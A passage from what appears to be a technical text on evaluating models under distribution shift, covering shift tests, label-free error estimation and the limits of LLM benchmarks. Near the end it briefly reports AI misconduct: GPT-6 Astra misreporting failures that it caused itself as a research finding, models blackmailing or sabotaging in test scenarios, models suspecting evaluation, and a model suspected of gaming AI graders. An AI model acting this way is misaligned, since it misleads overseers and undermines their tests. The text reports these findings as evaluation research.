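In the simulation, describing the tests in more detail also reduced the effective sample size. When tests were described only by distance and the west–east gradient, the effective sample size was 58% of the number of tests for clustered samples and 40% for lopsided ones. Adding three more characteristics, two of them irrelevant, and using finer categories reduced these figures to 13% and 19%, but did not worsen the average bias.

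Half of the 503 monitoring stations used to map nitrogen dioxide across Germany stand in the most densely populated 2% of the country. Concentrations are harder to predict in cities, where a linear model's residuals had three times the variance of those in rural areas. The weighted methods estimated typical errors 15% to 35% lower than the other methods did. Lower estimates make sense for a mostly rural map, but the effective sample size was only 63. If the errors were roughly normal, that alone would give the estimate a margin of error of about 17%, as large as the smaller corrections. Nobody has measured the map's true error, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

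### Weights and tuning in an engineering benchmark

Lawal and colleagues also used importance weights in their benchmark of methods that predict a range meant to contain the true value 95% of the time. Conformal prediction sets the width of this range from a model's errors on held-out calibration cases. The weighted version gives more weight to errors on cases that are common in deployment. If a new case's weight is so large that no finite range would reach 95% of the total weight, the method gives no answer.

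In the benchmark's moderate shift, the mix of cases changed but still overlapped with the training data. The researchers could test this cleanly on six of the seven data sets, where unweighted ranges contained the true value 91% of the time on average and 83% in the worst subgroup. Weighting raised these figures to 95% and 92% among the cases where it gave a range, but it gave no range for 26% of cases. This was common where the effective sample size was small. The weighted method gave no range for 76% of cases in the yacht data, where the effective size was seven, and for at most 1% in the data sets where it was above 120.

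The researchers had created the moderate shift themselves, so they could repeat the test with the exact weights. The method then declined 28% of cases instead of 26%. Better weight estimates would therefore not have helped, because there were too few relevant calibration cases.

Under the hardest shifts, the ranges from the 11 methods that always give an answer contained the true value only 40% to 75% of the time on average. Weighted conformal prediction gave no answer for 98% of cases in the five data sets that required extrapolation, which is the right result when no calibration case resembles the new ones. But it did give answers for 3% of the cases about old concrete, and its ranges contained the true value for only 67% of those.

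Lawal and colleagues tuned every method using only unweighted training data. As the previous section described, gains in validation predicted gains under the moderate shift but not under the hard ones. Tuning also helped less overall under the hard shifts. On data like the training data, it significantly improved five methods, with median gains of 3% to 14% on a score that penalises both wide ranges and misses. Under the moderate shift, only one improvement was clearly larger than chance, a 15% gain for NGBoost, a method that combines decision trees. Under the hard shifts, the median change was zero for most methods, and NGBoost's gain shrank to 5%.

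They did not try tuning with IWCV, which might have helped under the moderate shift but could not have done so under the seven hard ones. Five of those left no training cases to reweight, and in the other two, a new type of engine fault and an ageing air-quality sensor, the relation between inputs and label had changed.

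## Detecting shift and estimating error without deployment labels

Weights correct a validation score only for the kind of shift they were designed for. Before labels from deployment are available, an analyst can test whether the inputs have changed and try to estimate the error rate from the model's outputs. Both approaches are limited because unlabelled data do not show how labels now depend on inputs.

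### Telling training inputs from deployment inputs

The previous section used a classifier to estimate importance weights. A similar classifier can test for shift:

1. Pool equal numbers of training and deployment inputs, and mark each one with its source.
2. Split the pool at random into two halves, and train a classifier on one half to predict the source.
3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
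4. Use a binomial test to check whether the accuracy differs from the 50% expected from guessing.

A two-sample test checks whether two samples come from the same distribution. *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016) describes tests that use a classifier as a simple but little-explored kind.

If a classifier is given equal numbers of training and deployment inputs and has to tell them apart, the best accuracy it could reach is $\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\mathrm{TV}$, where TV is the total variation distance between the two input distributions. When region A's share of cases falls from 90% to 50%, the distance is 0.4, so the best accuracy is 70%. An accuracy near 50% can mean that the inputs haven't changed, or that the classifier is too weak or has too little data to find the difference.

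A shift can be statistically significant and still harmless. At the 5% level, a classifier trained to tell training inputs from deployment inputs needs an accuracy of about 60% on 100 held-out inputs, 51% on 10,000 and only 50.1% on a million. If no classifier could do better than 50.1%, the total variation distance between the two input distributions is 0.002, and covariate shift could change the model's error rate by at most 0.2 percentage points. Even a large covariate shift can be harmless if the model's error rate is the same across inputs.

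The test also misses any concept shift that doesn't change the distribution of inputs. In the example with flipped labels in region A, the classifier would still score 50%, no matter how many inputs it had.

*Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) also notes two practical drawbacks. Splitting the pool leaves fewer inputs for the test itself, which is a problem when samples are small, and accuracy is a coarse statistic, which makes real differences harder to detect.

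### Which tests detect which shifts

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (*Failing Loudly*, 2018) compared the classifier test with alternatives on handwritten digits and small photographs. They altered the test data, for example by adding noise to the images, rotating them or removing examples of one class, and counted how often each method detected the shift.

One alternative was the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. It was applied to one variable at a time, with a correction for the number of tests. Another alternative was maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares the averages of many functions of the inputs at once.

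| Method | 100 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS tests on the model's predicted class probabilities | 47% | 70% | 79% |
| KS tests on raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% |
| MMD on compressed images | 43% | 61% | Not run |
| Classifier test | 21% | 51% | 67% |

The best method needed only the outputs of the model already in use. With 10,000 images, it detected strong noise every time but weak noise only 10% of the time. A prior probability shift, created by removing examples of one class, was also hard to detect. The method found it 7% of the time with 200 images and 70% of the time with 10,000.

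Some of the shifts the tests detected were harmless. They found a shift between the standard training and test sets of the digit data, partly because the sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. In another data set, the training and deployment photographs showed objects from different ranges of angles. The tests detected the difference, but the model's accuracy did not fall.

Rabanser and colleagues suggest labelling the inputs that the classifier most confidently assigns to deployment and measuring the model's accuracy on them. In their experiments, this approximated deployment accuracy with a hundredth to a thousandth as many labels as the full sample would need. The approximation could be poor if only a small part of the deployment data looks unfamiliar, because the model's accuracy on that part is weak evidence of its accuracy on the rest.

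Later work has not found one best test. *ASK-NN* (2026) found in simulations that MMD was among the most powerful tests when the mean changed, but that a new nearest-neighbour test beat it when the variance changed.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, reproduced part of the 2018 results, with average differences of three to five percentage points. They also used artificial data streams in which the relationship between inputs and labels changed but the distribution of inputs did not. Tests on individual features missed the change in four of five families of streams, and found it in the fifth only because of a flaw in how the data were generated. MMD and tests on random combinations of variables found it in all five when applied to inputs and true labels together. Replacing the true labels with the model's predictions would remove this advantage, since the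 predictions depend only on the inputs.

They then introduced artificial label changes into 137.5 million rows from an online retailer's recommendation system. Three of the five tests raised false alarms on at least 98% of the unchanged blocks of data. One cause was columns that behaved like identification numbers, because the reference sample came from the first rows of a table and its identifiers differed from later ones. A fast version of MMD, with its threshold set on unchanged data, detected 80% of the blocks with strong changes and raised false alarms on 3% of unchanged blocks. It could not reliably detect changes that flipped fewer than 0.6% of the labels.

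### Detecting harm instead of difference

*Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (Lee, 2026) studied eight supply-chain classification tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. For each task, a model produced sets of answers meant to contain the right one 90% of the time. Standard tests, including MMD and the classifier test, detected shift in all eight tasks. But the share of sets containing the right answer fell by 0.1 percentage points in one task and by 77 in another. The tests' results had a correlation of at most 0.19 with the size of the fall.

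The model's reliance on its most important feature was a better guide to the fall in performance. Across 16 tasks, the two had a rank correlation of 0.85 for boosted trees, which add decision trees one after another to correct earlier errors. In the eight supply-chain tasks, the correlation was 0.83 for boosted trees but only 0.30 for random forests, so the measure does not suit every model.

Other methods look for signs that the model itself is struggling. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses the fact that it is easier to make a model contradict its own predictions on unfamiliar data. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, adapt this idea to pretrained networks for tabular data, which take labelled examples as part of their input and need no retraining for each task. Their method, CALD, has three steps:

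1. Briefly retrain the network's last layers to predict the right labels on a small labelled set and to contradict the network's original predictions on an unlabelled batch.
2. Record the loss on the labelled set. The two aims conflict when the batch resembles the labelled set, which keeps this loss high. They interfere less when the batch has shifted, so the loss is lower.
3. Raise an alarm if the loss is below nearly all the losses recorded with batches known to be unshifted.

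They tested two networks on 14 shifts. Seven lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 percentage points, which they counted as harmful. The table averages their results separately for the seven harmful shifts and the other seven.

| Method | Alarms on harmful shifts | Alarms on other shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| The model's confidence | 95% | 55% |
| CALD, first network (TabPFN) | 77% | 53% |
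| CALD, second network (TabICL) | 95% | 43% |

CALD's advantage over monitoring the model's confidence is modest and appears with only one of the networks. Nguyen and colleagues also used known shifted data to choose a setting for each test in this comparison, although they report similar average detection with a fixed setting. Some of the alarms in the last column may have been useful, since two of the "other" shifts lowered accuracy by 4.4 and 4.5 points.

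No monitor can track harm perfectly without labels. Under covariate shift, accuracy changes only if cases move into or out of the region where the model is wrong. A monitor without labels cannot locate that region, so it also reacts to movement elsewhere.

### Dividing a fall in performance between inputs and labels

With some deployment labels, an analyst can measure the fall in performance and look for its cause. The three-part division by Cai and colleagues, described earlier, uses the same kind of classifier as the test for shift. When the training and deployment samples are the same size, they weight each training case by the classifier's probability that it came from deployment, and each deployment case by the probability that it came from training. This weighting produces the shared distribution, on which they compare the old and new relations between inputs and labels.

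In their employment example, they divided the fall in accuracy between West Virginia and Maryland as follows:

| Source of the fall | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| More people of kinds that were common in both states but hard to predict | 0.8 |
| A different relation between recorded characteristics and employment | 6.3 |
| People of kinds that were rare or absent in West Virginia | 1.4 |

Each figure has a standard error of about one point, so only the second is clearly above zero. Cai and colleagues had caused this concept shift by leaving education out of the data. People in Maryland tend to have more education than people in West Virginia, so people with the same recorded characteristics had different chances of having a job in the two states. When education was included, a model trained in West Virginia was 70% accurate in Maryland, up from 61%. Reweighting the old data would have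 addressed only the smaller terms.

When a model trained only on people aged 25 or younger was used on all adults, its performance fell by 17.4 points. Nearly all of that fall came from inputs that were rare or absent in training, so the remedy was to collect data on older people.

Cai and colleagues also used the method to show that hiding a shift in the inputs can fail to help. They examined a satellite-image network trained to make its internal features look alike in training and deployment. Changed features accounted for 7.4 points of lost accuracy with ordinary training and only 1.7 with this training. But the loss from a changed relation between features and labels rose from zero to 5.3 points, so the network did no better overall, and a classifier test on its features would have been misleadingly reassuring.

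The division requires a representative labelled sample from deployment. The sample can be too small to train a new model, but it must be large enough to measure the error rate, including on inputs that both places share. If they share none, the division is impossible. *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics* (2022) tests separately for changes in the inputs, the labels and the relations between them when deployment labels are scarce. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) tests for both kinds of change, first overall and then in more detail.

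### Estimating accuracy from the model's confidence

A classifier usually assigns a probability to each class, and the highest probability is its confidence. If confidence matched accuracy in deployment, the classifier's average confidence would equal its accuracy. But models often stay overconfident on unfamiliar data, even after an analyst has corrected their confidence using data like the training data.

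Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, propose average thresholded confidence:

1. Measure the model's error rate on labelled validation data.
2. Find the threshold for which the share of validation cases with lower confidence equals that error rate.
3. Estimate the deployment error rate as the share of unlabelled deployment cases with confidence below the same threshold.

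Suppose a model gets 10% of validation cases wrong, and 10% of validation cases have confidence below 0.62. If 18% of deployment cases fall below 0.62, the estimated deployment error rate is 18%. The share of validation cases below the threshold only has to match the validation error rate, so those cases need not be the ones the model got wrong.

Garg and colleagues compared this method with average confidence and with a method that estimates error as the rate at which two models trained on the same data disagree. The table gives the average gap between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after confidence was corrected on validation data. The thresholding results use entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are, instead of the highest probability.

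| Shift | Average confidence | Disagreement | Thresholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs, newly collected or otherwise naturally different | 6.0 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Satellite images from other times and places | 12.8 | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Animals, same subtypes as in training | 10.5 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| Animals, new subtypes | 26.1 | 23.5 | 11.4 |

In the last row, the model might have learned "dog" from some breeds and then had to recognise others. Thresholding was still the best method, but an average error of 11 points could hide a serious failure.

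### Why every estimate needs an assumption

No method can estimate accuracy from unlabelled deployment data under every possible shift. Two deployment settings can have the same inputs but different labels. A method that uses no deployment labels must give the same estimate for both, even though the model's accuracy may differ. Garg and colleagues prove that accuracy can be determined for an arbitrary classifier only if the training distribution, the deployment inputs and the assumptions about the shift together leave just one possible relation between input and label.

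Even if we know that the shift is either covariate shift or prior probability shift, unlabelled data are not enough to determine the error rate. In the earlier medical example, where a symptom becomes more common, the unlabelled data are identical in the two cases, but the rule's error rate is 14% under prior probability shift and 21.6% under covariate shift.

More unlabelled deployment inputs would not help, because they would make the estimate of the input distribution more precise without identifying the relation between inputs and labels. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) makes the same point about guarantees for each class.

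Thresholding assumes that the share of low-confidence cases keeps matching the error rate. Garg and colleagues prove that this holds in a simple model where a misleading feature becomes more or less closely associated with the label. It can fail if the informative feature also changes within each class. Without deployment labels, an analyst cannot check which case applies.

Newer methods estimate error more accurately under particular assumptions. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026) looks for the distribution closest to the training data among those that match chosen statistics of the deployment inputs, and reports error estimates 30% to 70% better than those of earlier methods. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares the detector's predictions with the class frequencies in training. Most of its estimates were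 within 10 percentage points of the true error rate, and they were less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the mix of predicted classes. The comparison makes sense only if the true class frequencies stay roughly the same.

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) criticises existing methods for relying only on evidence from the model under evaluation, which may be confidently wrong. It adds evidence from a second, broadly trained model. This helps if the second model is right where the first is wrong, but the two may make the same mistakes.

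In tests on intensive care records, Ulichney and Coston's estimates tracked the true deployment risk better than methods that corrected only for covariate shift or only for missing labels. But their method depends on two explicitly stated assumptions that their data cannot directly test. One is the assumption about missing labels described earlier, and the other is that the relation between inputs and labels is the same in both populations.

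### Worst-case validation

An analyst who cannot say which shift will occur can instead bound the error over a set of plausible ones. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) does this for the conformal prediction ranges described in the previous section. Its experiments simulated shift in nine data sets by giving more weight to test cases at one end of the inputs' main direction of variation. Even when the shift was small, ranges designed to contain 95% of true values often contained fewer.

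Their method considers every distribution of prediction errors within a distance $\rho$ of the validation distribution. One of the distances they allow, the chi-squared divergence, gives a simple formula for error rates. If the error rate moves from $e$ to $e'$, the divergence is

$$\frac{(e'-e)^2}{2e(1-e)}.$$

Setting this equal to $\rho$ and solving gives the worst error rate in the set:

$$e' = e + \sqrt{2\rho\,e(1-e)}.$$

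The table applies this to the model with a 3.8% validation error. For the same distance, the last column shows what share of validation cases a prediction range must contain to guarantee 95% coverage throughout the set, ignoring sampling error.

| $\rho$ | Worst error rate | Required share of validation cases |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 6.5% | 97.3% |
| 0.10 | 12.4% | 99.1% |
| 0.89 | 29.3% | 99.9% |

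The bound does not require covariate shift, because it depends on how far the distribution of errors moves, not on what moved it. An error rate of 11% from a changed mix of regions corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.07$, and one of 12.4% from flipped labels corresponds to $\rho \approx 0.10$.

Choosing $\rho$ requires the analyst to assume how much worse the model might get, which is what they wanted to find out. The guarantee does not apply if the true shift is larger than $\rho$ allows, but setting $\rho$ very large may make the guarantee useless even though it holds. With 1,000 validation cases, the range in the last row depends on the one or two largest errors.

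Measuring the shift in the inputs does not settle which divergence value to use. The change in the mix of regions has a divergence of 0.89 measured on the cases, but the error rate moves by only 0.07 on the same scale. Using 0.89 would be safe for that shift, but it would give an error bound of 29.3% when the true error rate is 11%.

The choice of distance also excludes some shifts, because the distances that Cauchois and colleagues use are infinite if deployment produces errors of a size that never occurs under the validation distribution. If a new kind of engine fault causes prediction errors twice as large as any earlier fault did, the new distribution lies outside the set for every $\rho$. Cauchois and colleagues propose estimating a plausible $\rho$ from variation in the existing data, but call the method heuristic. It assumes that future shifts will resemble differences already in those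 data.

### Monitoring when labels arrive late

After a model is deployed, its inputs and predictions are available immediately, but labels may take months to arrive. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that methods for estimating performance in the meantime commonly assume that the relationship between inputs and labels has not changed. These methods can therefore miss a change in that relationship, which the labels would reveal once they arrived.

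A monitor can instead predict the model's errors. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) describes a 2024 method by Amoukou and colleagues that trains an error estimator and checks whether the predicted errors rise. The method can ignore harmless changes in the inputs, but the estimator may be wrong about new errors because it was trained on old ones.

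Repeated testing raises the chance of a false alarm. If nothing changes and an analyst runs an independent test at the 5% level every week, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is $1 - 0.95^{52} \approx 93\%$. Sequential tests control the chance of a false alarm over the whole period. One kind, the betting test, accumulates evidence like a gambler's winnings. In simulations for *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026), the betting test's false-alarm rate was at most 0.8% when the normal average score was known and up to 4.5% when it had to be estimated from 500 cases. With the same reference data, the betting test took an average of 35.7 steps to detect a shift, compared with 27.5 for a KS test.

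Even a few true labels allow a more direct check. Prediction-powered methods use a second model to predict the missing labels, then correct for its errors using cases with true labels. Suppose the deployed model has an error rate of 8% when measured against the predicted labels on 10,000 recent cases. On 200 randomly chosen cases with true labels, its error rate is 12% against the true labels and 9% against the predicted ones. The corrected estimate is $8\% + (12\% - 9\%) = 11\%$. Unlike an estimate made without true labels, this one can detect concept shift.

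*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) builds a sequential test for harmful shift that raises an alarm only when the model's average risk since release is too far above its normal level. This average can rise slowly after a long period of low risk. If the error rate jumps from 5% to 15% after 100 weeks, the average takes another 25 weeks to reach 7%.

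The labels that arrive first may also be unrepresentative. A bank that predicts default within 12 months learns of some defaults in the first three months, but it cannot confirm that a borrower has avoided default until the year is over, so the only three-month-old loans with final labels are defaults. The bank can avoid this bias by comparing the share of these loans that defaulted within three months with the three-month share for earlier loans. A rise would be an early warning, but the bank would still need to check whether the model had predicted it.

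## Benchmarks for general-purpose AI models as held-out tests

People use large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, for tasks as different as fixing software and summarising contracts. Developers can't cross-validate such a model, because ten folds would require training it ten times, which is too expensive. They instead compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. A benchmark serves as a held-out set because the developer trains the model on other data. Readers take the model's average score as an estimate of how well it will do on new tasks.

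In ordinary prediction, the held-out cases come from the training distribution $P$. Benchmark tasks come from neither $P$ nor the deployment distribution $Q$, because someone wrote or collected them separately. They have a distribution of their own, $B$. If $\hat R$ is the model's average loss on the benchmark, its error as an estimate of the risk in use has two parts:

$$\hat R - R_Q(f) = \big[\hat R - R_B(f)\big] + \big[R_B(f) - R_Q(f)\big].$$

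The first bracket contains only chance variation if the model is independent of the test questions, but it also contains a bias if the model has trained on them. The second bracket is zero if benchmark tasks and real tasks have the same distribution, and can be large if they don't.

### Test questions in the training data

Developers train language models on much of the public web, where popular benchmarks appear in code repositories, papers and forum posts. Contamination is the presence of test questions or close copies of them in the training data. It is a form of leakage because the model can recall answers during the test that it would have to work out in actual use.

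Suppose a model has memorised a share $c$ of the questions and answers the others with accuracy $a$. Its score is

$$c + (1-c)\,a.$$

A model with a true accuracy of $a = 60\%$ that has memorised a fifth of the questions scores 68%, which beats a model with a true accuracy of 65% that has memorised none. Contamination can therefore change models' ranking as well as their scores. Adding more questions from the same contaminated source would not help.

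One way to measure the bias is to write new questions of the same difficulty. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues commissioned about 1,200 school mathematics problems to match GSM8k, a widely used public benchmark. They checked that people solved both sets at about the same rate and that the solutions took similar numbers of steps. Models' accuracy was up to 8% lower on the new problems. Several model families did worse at almost every size, while many of the leading models showed little or no drop. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8k questions word for word tended to lose more accuracy, which suggests memorisation.

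The matching matters because scores can also drop when the new questions are harder, as probably happened with the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

Another way is to use questions published after the model's training data were collected. Wu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025). When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model, the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a public set of competition problems, it reproduced the rest exactly in 54.6% of cases. It did so for none of the problems published after its release. Contamination had also misled researchers who reported that rewarding this family of models at random improved its mathematics. On newly generated problems, only correct rewards helped consistently.

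*The SWE-Bench Illusion* (Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam, 2025) tested models' recall of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs from public Python projects. The researchers gave models only the description of a bug, with none of the project's code, and asked which file contained the bug. The best model was right 76% of the time, compared with at most 53% for projects outside the benchmark. The 23-point gap doesn't measure how inflated the benchmark's scores are, because a model must also fix the bug to score. Some of the gap may also come from general familiarity with famous projects, which would help a programmer working on them.

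Some benchmarks continually add dated questions. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests along with their release dates, so anyone can score a model only on problems newer than its training data. This is forward validation applied to test questions, and it has some of the same weaknesses. Few questions are new at any one time. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, which many developers have used as a test, has 30 problems a year. If a model solves 80% of them, its score has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, and the difference between its scores on two years' problems has a margin of about 20. A contest may also become harder from one year to the next, and a new problem may be a variation on an old one.

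### Benchmark tasks and real work

A clean benchmark still estimates $R_B$ rather than $R_Q$. Computers can easily grade answers only if the task has a clear right answer, and Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks therefore favor clear-cut tasks over the messier ones people do at work. If the model does better on clear-cut tasks, the score will be too high, just as the error rate was too low when most validation cases came from region A.

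Even within one profession, success rates can differ so much between kinds of task that no single benchmark score is right for every team. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs, 35% for launching them and 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. An agent with these rates would succeed on 59% of the tasks of a team whose work is 60% monitoring, 20% launching and 20% writing this code, but on only 33% if the mix were 10% monitoring, 30% launching and 60% writing code.

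Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has compared a benchmark index with its own staff's work. The index merges scores on many benchmarks into one scale. For the work tests, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, chose tasks that the group does regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use tools, as an employee would. The procedure has three steps:

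1. Give the model the task with the materials an employee would have.
2. Check the result against a rubric, a list of requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet.
3. Report the share of requirements met, averaged over five categories of task.

A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to the model. In October 2026, the best two of the six models tested, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. They did better on coding and data analysis than on tasks that required judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of runs returned nothing, then reported the failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

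In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the successors of those two. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were about level at the top of Epoch's index, but on Epoch's own hand-graded tasks GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points behind Fable 5.2. No model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

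A model can average 65% without finishing any task because the score gives partial credit. If a task had ten requirements and a model met each one 65% of the time independently, it would meet all ten 1.3% of the time. At 82% per requirement, it would meet all ten 14% of the time. Real requirements are not independent or equally hard, and Hong and her co-authors warned in October that the models may have met mostly the easier ones. The 17-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much editing time one model would save compared with the other.

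The gap also rests on a narrow sample of work. All the tasks come from one research organisation, and Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, which describes the project's first attempt, calls this kind of evaluation subjective. Suppose the November average also covered five categories, and the difference between the two models varied across them with a standard deviation of 15 points. Treating the categories as a random sample of similar work, the 95% margin of error for the average difference would be

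$$2.78 \times \frac{15}{\sqrt5} \approx 19 \text{ points},$$

which is more than the gap itself. The models could then be equally good on other work of this kind. The set of tasks also changes as models improve. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. That keeps the test difficult, but it also means that the average leaves out work that models already do well.

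Other tests of professional work put the same two models in the opposite order. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Fable 5.2 on Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of multi-step assignments. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), Astra's score covered all 122 tasks but Fable's covered only 113, because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. If Fable averaged 50% on its 113 tasks, including the other nine would have raised or lowered its score by at most 3.7 points, so the missing tasks could explain much of the gap but not all of it.

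GPT-6.2 Astra also came first on GDPx, a set of 206 tasks that Kan, Megalaa and colleagues built with 14 specialist partners, but they found it weak at software engineering (*Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, 2026). They object to benchmarks that choose fields by their share of the economy, and prefer fields where they expect the best models to matter most, such as chip design and biology. Neither choice is right for every user, because each sets a different $B$, and users such as a law firm and a chip designer have different $Q$s.

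The same thing happened with the previous pair of models. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 on Epoch's overall index, 166 to 164, but behind on its software engineering benchmarks, 164 to 167. The second comparison is more useful to a software company.

How the answers are graded can matter as much as the mix of tasks. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi describes mostly negative feedback from users of GPT-6.2 Astra, who found that it solved very hard problems but often misjudged what they wanted. However, people who post complaints are not a representative sample of users. Zvi also thinks the model is good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might help to explain why it did worse when Epoch's staff graded the work by hand.

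### Training on cases that resemble the test

A developer who finds a weakness on a benchmark may train the model on similar cases. Even if none of those cases copies a test question, the score is then weaker evidence of how the model performs beyond the benchmark. Testing the model on new questions of a type it was trained on is like testing a diagnostic model on new scans from patients in its training data, and it doesn't show how the model will handle other types of question.

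Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) measured this effect at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to reduce misbehaviour in fictional scenarios that tempt a model to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 had finished its initial training before Anthropic published the scenarios, so the scenarios themselves could not have contaminated it. They trained versions of this model on different data and counted how often each one misbehaved in the test.

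| Additional training data | Amount (tokens) | Misbehaviour in the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Test-like scenarios in which the model behaves well | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of scenarios, with the model explaining its values | 30 million | 3% |
| More of these explained scenarios | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million | 1% |

A token is a word or part of a word. In the advice data, a user faced the temptation and the model only gave an opinion, so these conversations looked much less like the test than the test-like scenarios, in which the model itself faced the temptation and had to act.

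Training on test-like scenarios lowered the model's failure rate on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Training on the advice data matched the best result in the table with about 1/28 as much data, and the resulting model also had the best overall misbehaviour score on an older version of the audit. The test scores in the last two rows alone gave no reason to prefer either model.

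Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that Anthropic had trained on test-like scenarios, showed the same pattern. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but in situations very different from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had trained with the broader methods. The two models also differed in other ways, so the experiments with Sonnet 4 are better evidence about the cause.

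Training on broader material that contained no examples of the model answering users also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about AIs that behave well and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although most of the material had nothing to do with blackmail.

The quality of the training answers mattered. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit the constitution better, the misbehaviour rate was 19% instead of 1%. Using training data that differs from the test is therefore not enough to make training carry over.

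Kutasov and colleagues compared many versions of their data on the tempting scenarios, so those scenarios partly served as a validation set. The audits are better evidence that the advice data helped beyond those scenarios. However, the audits also cover a limited set of failures, and the researchers say they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations neither test includes. Most experiments used small or mid-sized models.

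Models that suspect they are being tested may also behave differently in the test than in use. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests for *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

### What benchmark scores do predict

Benchmark scores are still informative. A model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others, even when the tasks look different. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that three underlying dimensions accounted for about 97% of the variation in standard benchmark scores across about 100 public models. They could also predict how well a stronger model, GPT-4, would perform as an agent from its results on simpler, non-agentic tests.

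One would expect such agreement if models differ mainly in general ability, and it resembles the pattern among image classifiers, whose rankings largely carry over from one test set to another. If scores mostly reflected memorised questions, the agreement would be hard to explain unless the same models had memorised the questions of every benchmark.

Success on real tasks has risen along with benchmark scores. OpenAI estimates that, among its research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, agents completed 23% in March 2026 and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects from fields such as architecture and video production, and human judges decide whether the AI's work is at least as good as a paid professional's. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports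 that the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the index was released, and that Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%. Any two measures that rise over time will be correlated, whatever the reason, so these figures support using benchmarks to judge the direction of progress more than its size.

Forecasts from past scores can also be wrong. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) note in *The Epoch Brief* that Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the Epoch index, higher than expected from the earlier trend for reasoning models.

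In Epoch's October round of work tests, two models that were two points apart on the index tied on real work. In the November round, two models with about the same index score were 17 points apart. Close agreement across many models of very different ability can still leave the order of the leading few uncertain.

A user can therefore use benchmarks to rule out much weaker models, then try the rest on a sample of their own tasks. Suppose one model's success rate on the user's tasks is 10 percentage points higher than another's, and on 30% of tasks exactly one of the two succeeds. About 80 randomly chosen tasks are then enough to pick the better model 95% of the time. The user should keep those tasks off the public web, or later models may be trained on them.
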